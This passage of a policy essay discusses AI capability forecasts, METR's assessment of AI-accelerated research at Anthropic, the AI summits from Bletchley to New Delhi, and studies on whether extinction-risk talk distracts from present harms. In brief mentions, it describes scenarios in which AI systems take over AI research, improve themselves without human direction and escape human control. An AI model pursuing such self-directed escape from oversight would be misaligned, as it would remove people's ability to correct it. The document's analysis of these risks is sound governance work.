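Companies' own data also show shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap shows that reading the chart as a forecast of ordinary work is risky. METR's own measurements may still be correct, because Naam was testing other people's extrapolations, which estimate a horizon from a model's scores on other benchmarks.

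A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. If AI were improving as fast at messy work as at tidy work, the gap would give a government less than two extra years. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the case for acting early will weaken, but four months of data from one company are not enough to show whether it will.

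### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

If AI systems speed up AI research, forecasts based on past trends could underestimate the pace of progress. METR investigated this at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

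METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025.

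The public evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The assessment also provides little evidence about judgment. METR (2026) tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

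According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could reveal that it had relied on redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redactions matter more because METR said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

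### Anthropic's threshold, and who could check it

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI greatly accelerating research, which the company can meet through either observed or expected acceleration. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

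METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It made the announcement in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said it based the judgment on the overall rate of progress and "on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models. METR's review may have influenced the announcement, but a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such information.

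Here a company changed its official risk assessment because of what it expects to happen, which is the clearest form of the future-capability framing. Outsiders have few ways to examine that expectation.

METR is the best placed, because it has seen the private data and has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. But METR works with Anthropic's permission and cannot publish what Anthropic withholds. Its usual pre-release tests are also much smaller. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities, and said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

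Investors can sue over false statements in a share filing, but a court would ask whether Anthropic misled them, not whether its forecast was sound. Rival companies have the expertise to judge the forecast, but Anthropic wants to keep the information from them. Congress could demand the files. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. That would at least put the evidence before people whom voters can remove, though members of Congress would need technical staff to make sense of it.

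METR has no legal powers over Anthropic like those the Dutch data protection authority used to fine the finance minister. The people who might bear the risk also had no part in the assessment. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff, but a sharp speedup in AI research could affect almost anyone.

Secrecy has a justification here. If the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could cause the acceleration that worries METR. A government body with secure premises could read them without that danger, and it could examine several companies by the same standard.

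### The evidence dilemma

Anthropic's announcement illustrates what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and too late. The dilemma arises because AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess.

The earlier example shows the effect each mistake might have. Suppose the government assumes a four-month doubling time and starts its law at once, but the true figure is seven months. The law takes effect in month 24 and models reach the 40-hour line in month 30, so developers spend six months obeying a rule that was not yet needed. Now suppose the government assumes seven months and waits six months for evidence, but the true figure is four. Models cross the line in month 17, thirteen months before the law takes effect in month 30.

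The choice depends on how bad the harm could be and how easily a government could repeal the rule, because the shorter delay is not always the less harmful mistake. Six months of unnecessary testing might cost developers some money, but a badly designed licensing system could protect the largest companies from competition for decades. Thirteen months without a rule may pass without incident.

Governments can make the dilemma less severe by starting with measures they would not much regret. A duty to report test results costs little and produces evidence for later decisions. A rule with an expiry date forces legislators to reconsider it. Governments can also agree in advance that stricter rules will apply once models reach a certain ability, so that no one has to comply with those rules if models never reach it. This approach depends on measuring the ability well. METR's original tasks are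 already too short to measure the best models, and the most informative data on research acceleration belong to the companies that the rules would restrict.

### Capability, adoption and harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even a perfect measure of AI capability would leave out how people use AI. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products, which depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. GPT-4 did well on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn very little from this about whether it could practise law.

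On this view, policymakers have many chances to intervene between the development of a capable model and widespread harm, so a rising time horizon does not set a deadline for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning measures that help society cope with whatever happens. For example, they would rely mainly on email filters and other defences for recipients to stop AI-written phishing emails, since the model cannot detect whether a persuasive message is a fraud. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Better defences also take time to build, so their argument is not a reason to wait.

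Narayanan and Kapoor later narrowed the dispute in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with three *AI 2027* authors. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. All five agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if systems that strong arrived and spread in the near future, and that governments should build the capacity to follow what AI companies are doing. Narayanan and Kapoor still doubted that such systems were close. Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests in November 2026 and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

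Their argument is persuasive for jobs, schools and hospitals, where thousands of organisations must change before the effects become large, but much less so for research inside an AI company. Anthropic, for example, builds the models, employs the researchers who use them and can deploy a new version to its staff at once, so it can adopt new capabilities with almost no delay. The argument is also much less persuasive for a criminal group that needs only one capable model, although its members still have to carry out the attack and get past any defences.

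### How past forecasts have fared

A government that plans around AI forecasts should know how accurate past ones have been. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

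Todd's revenue figures are his most relevant result for Narayanan and Kapoor, because revenue depends on adoption. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. So customers also took up AI faster than forecasters expected. But revenue is a crude measure of adoption. A few industries might account for most of it, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of Todd's figures and still expect hospitals to change slowly. Revenue also does not measure harm.

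A careful forecast can quickly go out of date. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, already above what the long-run trend implied. By early March, with Claude Opus 4.6 measured at about 12 hours, Cotra considered that guess much too low.

Forecasts can also overestimate progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of less than four hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than in earlier years. The next year, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by 15 to 30%. METR's estimate for Anthropic was far higher. A legislature that had based its timetable on Greenblatt's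 view in either year would have needed to revise it within months.

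## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

In 2023 the British government expected AI companies to release much more powerful models within a year or so, and it called an international summit on the dangers. Ministers, executives and researchers met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The theme widened from the dangers of frontier AI to jobs, public services and economic development. If a focus on future capabilities excludes affected communities, we would expect the later summits to have included more of them.

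### Why Bletchley was small and narrow

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) picked out two risks for discussion: loss of control over advanced systems, and misuse, such as a criminal or terrorist using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack. The government said it did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or mass automation, but it thought other forums, such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima AI Process, could deal with them better. It said its own white paper on AI regulation covered these problems at home.

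The government planned for about 100 participants because it wanted a small, focused discussion. Matt Clifford, an investor who helped plan the event, added that the venue was small, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). He also said that the only companies present would be those building the most powerful models, so that the summit could scrutinise them properly.

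Prime Minister Rishi Sunak defended the emphasis on extreme risks in a speech a week before the summit. He said people did not need to lose sleep over these risks yet, but the consequences would be incredibly serious if the risks materialised. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, he asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".

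Dividing the work between institutions was reasonable in principle. The Council of Europe was already negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, which is a stronger instrument than anything Bletchley produced. Sunak's doubt about legislating is much less convincing for present harms. Governments may not have understood frontier models in 2023, but they had already spent years with the opportunity to study software that helps decide who gets a loan or a benefit. The Dutch data protection authority had published its findings on childcare benefit three years earlier.

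### Who filled the places

About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The guest list in the government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names organisations rather than people. It includes 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry bodies, 27 governments besides the UK's, and 7 international organisations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States. The companies on the list included Sony, the defence company Helsing and the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, so the organisers did not keep strictly to Clifford's rule.

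The group of 46 was very mixed. It included Stanford and Oxford universities, the RAND Corporation and the funder Open Philanthropy, as well as *civil society* in the usual sense of organisations that are neither government nor business. One of these was the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. The list included no trade unions.

### The open letter

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. Three British groups coordinated it: the TUC, a federation of unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns to give communities a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which works on digital rights. The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They called it a closed-door event, too focused on speculation about remote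 existential risks from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules.

The signatories thought the summit was neglecting present harms, such as employers firing people by algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by identity or postcode, and police using discredited software to predict crime. They wanted the people most exposed to such harms to have an equal say at the summit and in the work that followed. They argued that solving present problems would "lay the foundations" for managing future risks, which they did not dismiss. This position is milder than the distraction argument, though the two often appear together.

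According to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, the signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, and union federations from Europe and the United States. One of the federations, the International Trade Union Confederation, had 191 million members, though that figure doesn't measure how many of them had a view on the summit.

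Judging by the guest list, the signatories were right that the government had left out the unions. Their claim that big technology companies dominated the event is harder to assess. Academic and civil society bodies outnumbered industry on the list, and two of the signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were on it. But the list does not show who spoke, or who stayed for the second day, when political leaders met the heads of the AI companies.

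### What the delegates inside thought

Amba Kak, who runs AI Now, a research institute critical of the large technology companies, attended both days of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Speaking to ministers and executives on the second day, Kak described being "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room" and warned that a handful of companies were gaining too much power over the economy (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak, 2023). Kak welcomed the companies' new promise to let others test their models before release, but thought it was fragile because no law required it. Kak also asked what would happen to systems already on the market, whose effects on jobs and privacy were known.

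Twelve civil society participants, both individuals and organisations, signed the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, and then to add independent testing, ways for people to seek redress, and powers for regulators to punish companies. They wrote that there was already a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy lapses and other harms, and that a society without the institutions to deal with these would be underprepared for later ones. One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, so support for the demand extended beyond groups focused on present harms.

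The signatories, who had attended the summit, acknowledged that they were "a limited few" and could not adequately convey the views of the communities affected, especially those outside the Global North.

### Present harms in the Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They acknowledged that AI posed significant risks in housing, employment, education, health and justice. They listed fairness, privacy and bias among the matters to address, all of which they called "critically important". But they limited their agenda for action to frontier AI, where they would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies such as safety testing.

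The practical results split the same way. The countries backed a scientific review, which became the International AI Safety Report. Some of them agreed with the leading companies that governments would help test new models before release, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute. Participants called for addressing present harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, but mostly pointed to work elsewhere.

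The government had consulted people outside the summit beforehand. It counted 24 events with hundreds of participants, some organised with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the industry body techUK. Clifford also took questions on X, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, did so on LinkedIn. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of what people said at these events, lists worries about bias, fraud, deepfakes and jobs. Some participants suggested that citizens should help gather information about how AI affects society.

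These views came too late to change the summit's scope. The government had published its five objectives on 4 September, the four partner events took place in October, and the summary is dated 31 October, the day before the summit opened. Amsterdam had also consulted its Participation Council after choosing the project. The most visible effect of the events is a promise that the new AI Safety Institute would examine a wide range of risks, including the social harms that participants had raised, though the government might have given the institute the same remit without them.

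Groups that wanted a wider discussion could go to the AI Fringe, a separate programme that complemented the summit. Its organisers aimed to include communities that earlier discussions of AI safety had left out, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Perspectives from the AI Fringe 2023*. The programme also included a People's Panel on AI. The first summit therefore already separated the governments and companies making agreements from the broader public discussion.

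### Seoul: a wider agenda and a shorter guest list

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* calls it a "mini summit". The agenda now covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. Ten countries and the European Union signed the declaration, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions of how to govern AI.

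The participant list, in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), allows a direct comparison with Bletchley:

| Type of organisation | Bletchley | Share | Seoul | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments, including hosts | 28 | 23% | 20 | 40% |
| International organisations | 7 | 6% | 3 | 6% |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 38% | 9 | 18% |
| Industry | 40 | 33% | 18 | 36% |
| Total | 121 | 100% | 50 | 100% |

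This summit added inclusivity to the agenda, but it was a smaller event, and outside groups made up a smaller share of the guests than at the previous one. The number of academic and civil society bodies fell by 80%, and the number of industry bodies by 55%. Again, there were no trade unions.

Six South Korean groups objected to the 2024 AI Seoul Summit the day before it opened. They wanted a forum where all countries and many kinds of stakeholder could take part equally, not "an elite club of a few developed countries", according to *South Korea and Britain host AI summit with safety top of agenda*. The *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024), issued by the lawyers' association Minbyun and the five other groups, also accused South Korea's science ministry of contradicting itself. The ministry wanted to stop the misuse of deepfakes, but it defended the lack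 of penalties in a planned AI law by arguing that excessive regulation could hold back industry. The groups asked the incoming parliament for a law that would protect people's safety and rights.

British critics thought the content had improved. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, who had helped coordinate the 2023 letter, thought the summit's main achievement was its attention to known harms. He pointed to a new £8.5 million British research programme that would study AI's effects on society as well as its technical faults. But Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had places at both summits, said the shortage of unions and civil society had "not necessarily been remedied". Davies also told Computer Weekly that civil society had little contact with the leadership of the new safety institutes (*AI Seoul Summit review*, 2024).

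Companies made the most specific promises. Sixteen signed voluntary safety commitments, which included not developing or deploying a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk. Davies argued that governments needed legal powers to keep products off the market before negotiating such agreements, because companies could walk away from a voluntary arrangement. Without those powers, more seats for civil society would have increased its influence over promises that nobody could enforce.

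### The consultation before Paris

France called its event the AI Action Summit and chose five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Before the summit, a group of French and international organisations worked with the French presidency to consult the public and experts. The Future Society, the nonprofit that led the expert consultation, describes the exercise in *Citizens and Experts Unite* as the first consultation this extensive for a global AI summit.

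The public half ran online from 16 September to 4 November 2024. People submitted proposals and voted for, against or neutral on each other's. *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), a report named after the question participants were asked, records 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes. The organisers accepted 502 of the proposals. They took more than 60% of votes in favour as a sign of consensus, and lower support with more than 15% of votes against as a sign of controversy. They then grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ones.

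Participants answered a question about the public good with worries about both present and future systems, and the popular ideas do not fit neatly into either framing. Thirty-four proposals called for monitoring the spread of AI and keeping it under human control, partly to prevent a loss of control. Another 27 would have limited AI to particular uses, and 20 asked for common ethical rules and global governance, including regular scientific reports like those on climate change. Participants also wanted to protect jobs and artists' work. Fourteen proposals to end the use of AI altogether divided the voters.

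The participants were volunteers, so their votes cannot represent the views of any national population. The organisers also chose the question, which asked how AI should serve the public good, not whether governments should slow it down. As in Arnstein's example of the mothers who asked for playgrounds, people could vote only on the proposals they were shown, but here they could also add their own.

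More than 200 experts and organisations contributed to the other half, among them universities, nonprofits and unions. *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit* (2024), published by the participation company Make.org, combines the results into five priorities with specific requests:

| Priority | Examples of what the organisers requested |
|---|---|
| Global governance | A scientific panel on AI risks, and a formal role for civil society and the Global South |
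| Safe and responsible AI | A public report card on companies' commitments, and clear thresholds for oversight |
| Education and work | A global education initiative, and a task force on disruption to jobs |
| Environment | Mandatory efficiency standards that outsiders can audit |
| Public interest uses | A shared "AI Commons" initiative, and a global charter |

### What France did with the answers

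The organisers presented these results on 9 December, two months before the leaders met. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, thanked the participants and said she was glad they were "calling us to action", since action was the summit's aim, but she made no commitments on France's behalf.

Some of the summit's results resemble the requests made in the consultation. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* reports that Kenya, Germany, Chile and others founded Current AI, a platform for public interest AI. This is close to the "AI Commons" idea. But France had made public interest AI a theme of its own, and the consultation's question already assumed it. UN members had likewise promised a scientific panel on AI in September 2024, while the public was still voting. It is hard to identify a decision that France made because of the consultation.

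The participants had also asked for stronger regulation, but the summit "looked to tools not rules", according to AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report*. The final statement was weak on loss of control, which some of the public had mentioned. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. People worried about future capabilities were now complaining that their concerns had been neglected, as people worried about present harms had in 2023. The United States and Britain did not sign the statement.

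Paris was more open than Bletchley. Almost 1,000 people from business, government and civil society attended the first day, and civil society was due to supply about a third of the participants. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the summit's statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counted around 100 side events over ten days, some independent of the French government.

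Much of the added participation happened at those side events. The Future Society presented the consultation's results to nearly 100 experts at an official side event, "Global AI Governance: Empowering Civil Society", according to Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank that helped run the event. The world leaders had their own programme on the second day. Kak returned as a delegate, and she and Myers West complained in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* that industry and governments were setting the terms of the AI race in closed-door conversations outside the summit.

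A pledge at the summit did include protection for at least one affected group, data enrichment workers, who label and check the data used to train AI models, often for low pay. *The AI Action Summit*, by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society, says the pledge drew on the nonprofit's guidelines. An agenda limited to frontier risks would probably have left these workers out, so they gained from the broader one even if few of them were present. But the pledge will only help them if the companies keep it.

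### New Delhi and the missing secretariat

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 around the themes of people, planet and progress. It was the first summit in the series to be held in a developing country, which partly answered the Korean groups' objection that the summits were an elite club. The groups had asked for more countries and more kinds of people to be included. A new host meets only the first demand, because a country's government and the people affected by AI there can want quite different things.

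The series has continued to grow. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) points to greater international participation at Paris and New Delhi, a New Delhi Declaration, and hosts announced through 2028. It also finds that the summits still depend on informal arrangements, an ad hoc secretariat and the host's preferred agenda, which limits their long-term effect on policy.

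This is a serious weakness for affected groups. Seoul's signatories promised to include more stakeholders, and participants in the Paris consultation asked for a lasting role for civil society, but the next host can ignore both. A permanent secretariat could at least publish what each consultation recommended and what governments did about it, so that a group that missed one summit could cite that record at the next.

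### Whether the theme made the difference

Seoul is the strongest evidence that a broader theme is not enough to broaden participation. Its organisers put inclusivity on the agenda but cut attendance from academia and civil society much more than from industry. Paris had far more attendees, and thousands of people took part in its consultation. But nobody had to act on the results, so the exercise reached only "consultation", the fourth of eight rungs on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. The few civil society delegates at Bletchley may have had better access to ministers than most of the thousand people in Paris, because they attended the same small meetings as the ministers.

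Comparing the four summits cannot isolate the effect of the theme, because the host government, the size of the event and the budget also changed each time. Bletchley Park could not have held the Paris crowd whatever the subject, and France might have consulted the public about frontier AI had it chosen that theme. A simpler explanation is that attendance depends on the venue and budget, and attendees' influence depends on how willing the host is to share power.

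No host has held a summit on catastrophic risk that gave unions, patient groups or a random sample of the public a real part in the decisions, and doing so would be a useful test. Frontier AI is a harder subject for most people than their own workplace, but the French public raised the risk of losing control of AI without being asked about it.

### The UN Dialogue and the Manchester Compact

According to CSIS, some European officials wanted to stop holding summits after Paris and concentrate on existing commitments at the UN and elsewhere. The UN has since set up its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its mandate comes from the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, in which UN members promised a dialogue involving governments and "all relevant stakeholders". All 193 members can take part, so the UN has gone further than any summit towards including poorer countries. The position of other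 groups is less certain. Unions and rights organisations can plausibly claim to be relevant, but governments negotiate any final UN agreement, and small organisations still have to pay for travel.

Britain has meanwhile returned to the subject it chose in 2023. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of the largest economies to secure a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before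 a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). British groups that want enforceable rules at home therefore have a strong interest in what the Compact contains.

The parties to the Compact would be governments. Unions and civil society could try to influence them through the G20's engagement groups, such as the Labour 20 and the Civil 20, which send recommendations to the leaders. That would give unions a recognised channel, which they did not have at Bletchley. But each presidency decides how much to use these groups, and the leaders can ignore them. The timing is better than in 2023, when the government fixed its objectives two months before the summit and held most of its consultation afterwards. This time it has until 2027, and it could ask people what the Compact should cover before negotiations start.

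## Does attention to extinction risk crowd out present harms?

The unions and campaigners who wrote to Rishi Sunak before the Bletchley summit feared that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from people whom AI already harms. Others made this point more bluntly in 2023, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru repeated it in 2026. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* (2024) answered.

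Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, collected versions of the distraction argument from two unlikely allies: Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. The *Nature* editors thought that talk of doom suited technology companies, but Clegg, an executive at one of the largest, was asking for less of it.

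People who make the argument may have any of five claims in mind, and each could be true without the others:

| Claim | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction |
| Media coverage | Editors run fewer stories on present harms than they otherwise would |
| Research effort | Researchers who would have studied present harms study extinction instead |
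| Money | Funders move grants from present harms to extinction risk |
| Lawmakers' time | Legislators spend less time on present harms than they otherwise would |

All five are hard to test because ChatGPT's release in late 2022 raised interest in all AI topics. Suppose a newspaper went from 100 AI stories a year, 40 of them on present harms, to 300 stories, 90 of them on present harms. Its coverage of present harms more than doubled, but their share fell from 40% to 30%. Story counts cannot show whether extinction risk crowded anything out, because that depends on what the editors would have printed without it.

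### The argument, premise by premise

Most supporters of the argument have made it in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restated it formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Their version begins with four effects that talk of existential risk supposedly has, and adds the premise that these effects distract from real harms. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute.

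| Supposed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can support both kinds of work |
| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Partly; they are prominent, but so are academics and civil society | Probably not; executives in tobacco and energy also dominated, usually by playing risks down | It could |
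| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Probably not; companies use other tactics | Yes, if they also play down current harms |
| Politicians focus laws on future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. They are most convincing on investment, where ChatGPT plausibly explains both the spending and the worry about extinction. Their evidence on companies is thin. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called biased pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable", and agreements that whistleblowers say kept OpenAI's staff from alerting regulators. Neither example is evidence of what executives say in meetings with ministers. The evidence on politicians is out of date. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills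 on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, but he signed a narrower law on those risks a year later.

They also doubt that attention is zero-sum, because worrying about extinction may lead people to think about other risks. But they accept that it could cause some distraction. For example, someone concerned with present harms might pay to clean biased and toxic text out of training data, work that someone concerned with extinction might consider useless.

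The paper is weakest on the Bletchley summit. It argues that international meetings naturally focus on global problems, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss. But governments also address habitat loss at separate UN summits on biodiversity. The comparison would reassure someone harmed by a biased benefits system only if ministers also held a meeting of similar weight on present harms. The nearest equivalent in 2023 was the negotiation of the Council of Europe's treaty on AI.

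The four effects also leave out the simplest version of the argument, which is that attention is finite. Grunewald reports that Blake Richards and three co-authors made this argument in the magazine *Noema* and added that people take cues from one another about what to attend to. Grunewald accepts that attention is finite but points out that concern about extinction could draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, or bring more of it to AI's other harms. Which of these happens is an empirical question.

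### What extinction headlines did to people's worries

The best evidence concerns the public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

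In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the tone consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

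Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the last experiment, they answered three questions about each outcome: whether AI would cause it or could cause it, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi added the questions on likelihood and impact in the second experiment, after realising that the capability question probably mixed the two.

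The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
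| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and most of the changes in that concern were increases.

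One result does favour the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment found a small rise instead. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a slight fall but not with one of 0.42. However, the third experiment, though larger, included only Americans, while half the people in the second were British, so it could not test whether British readers react differently. The article's title is slightly more definite than this evidence allows.

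In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Gilardi concluded that people are "much more worried about present risks", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. But a LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, objects that participants may have thought extinction less likely without being less concerned about it. Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, although extinction would be far worse than biased software, so they may not have used the scale as the researchers intended.
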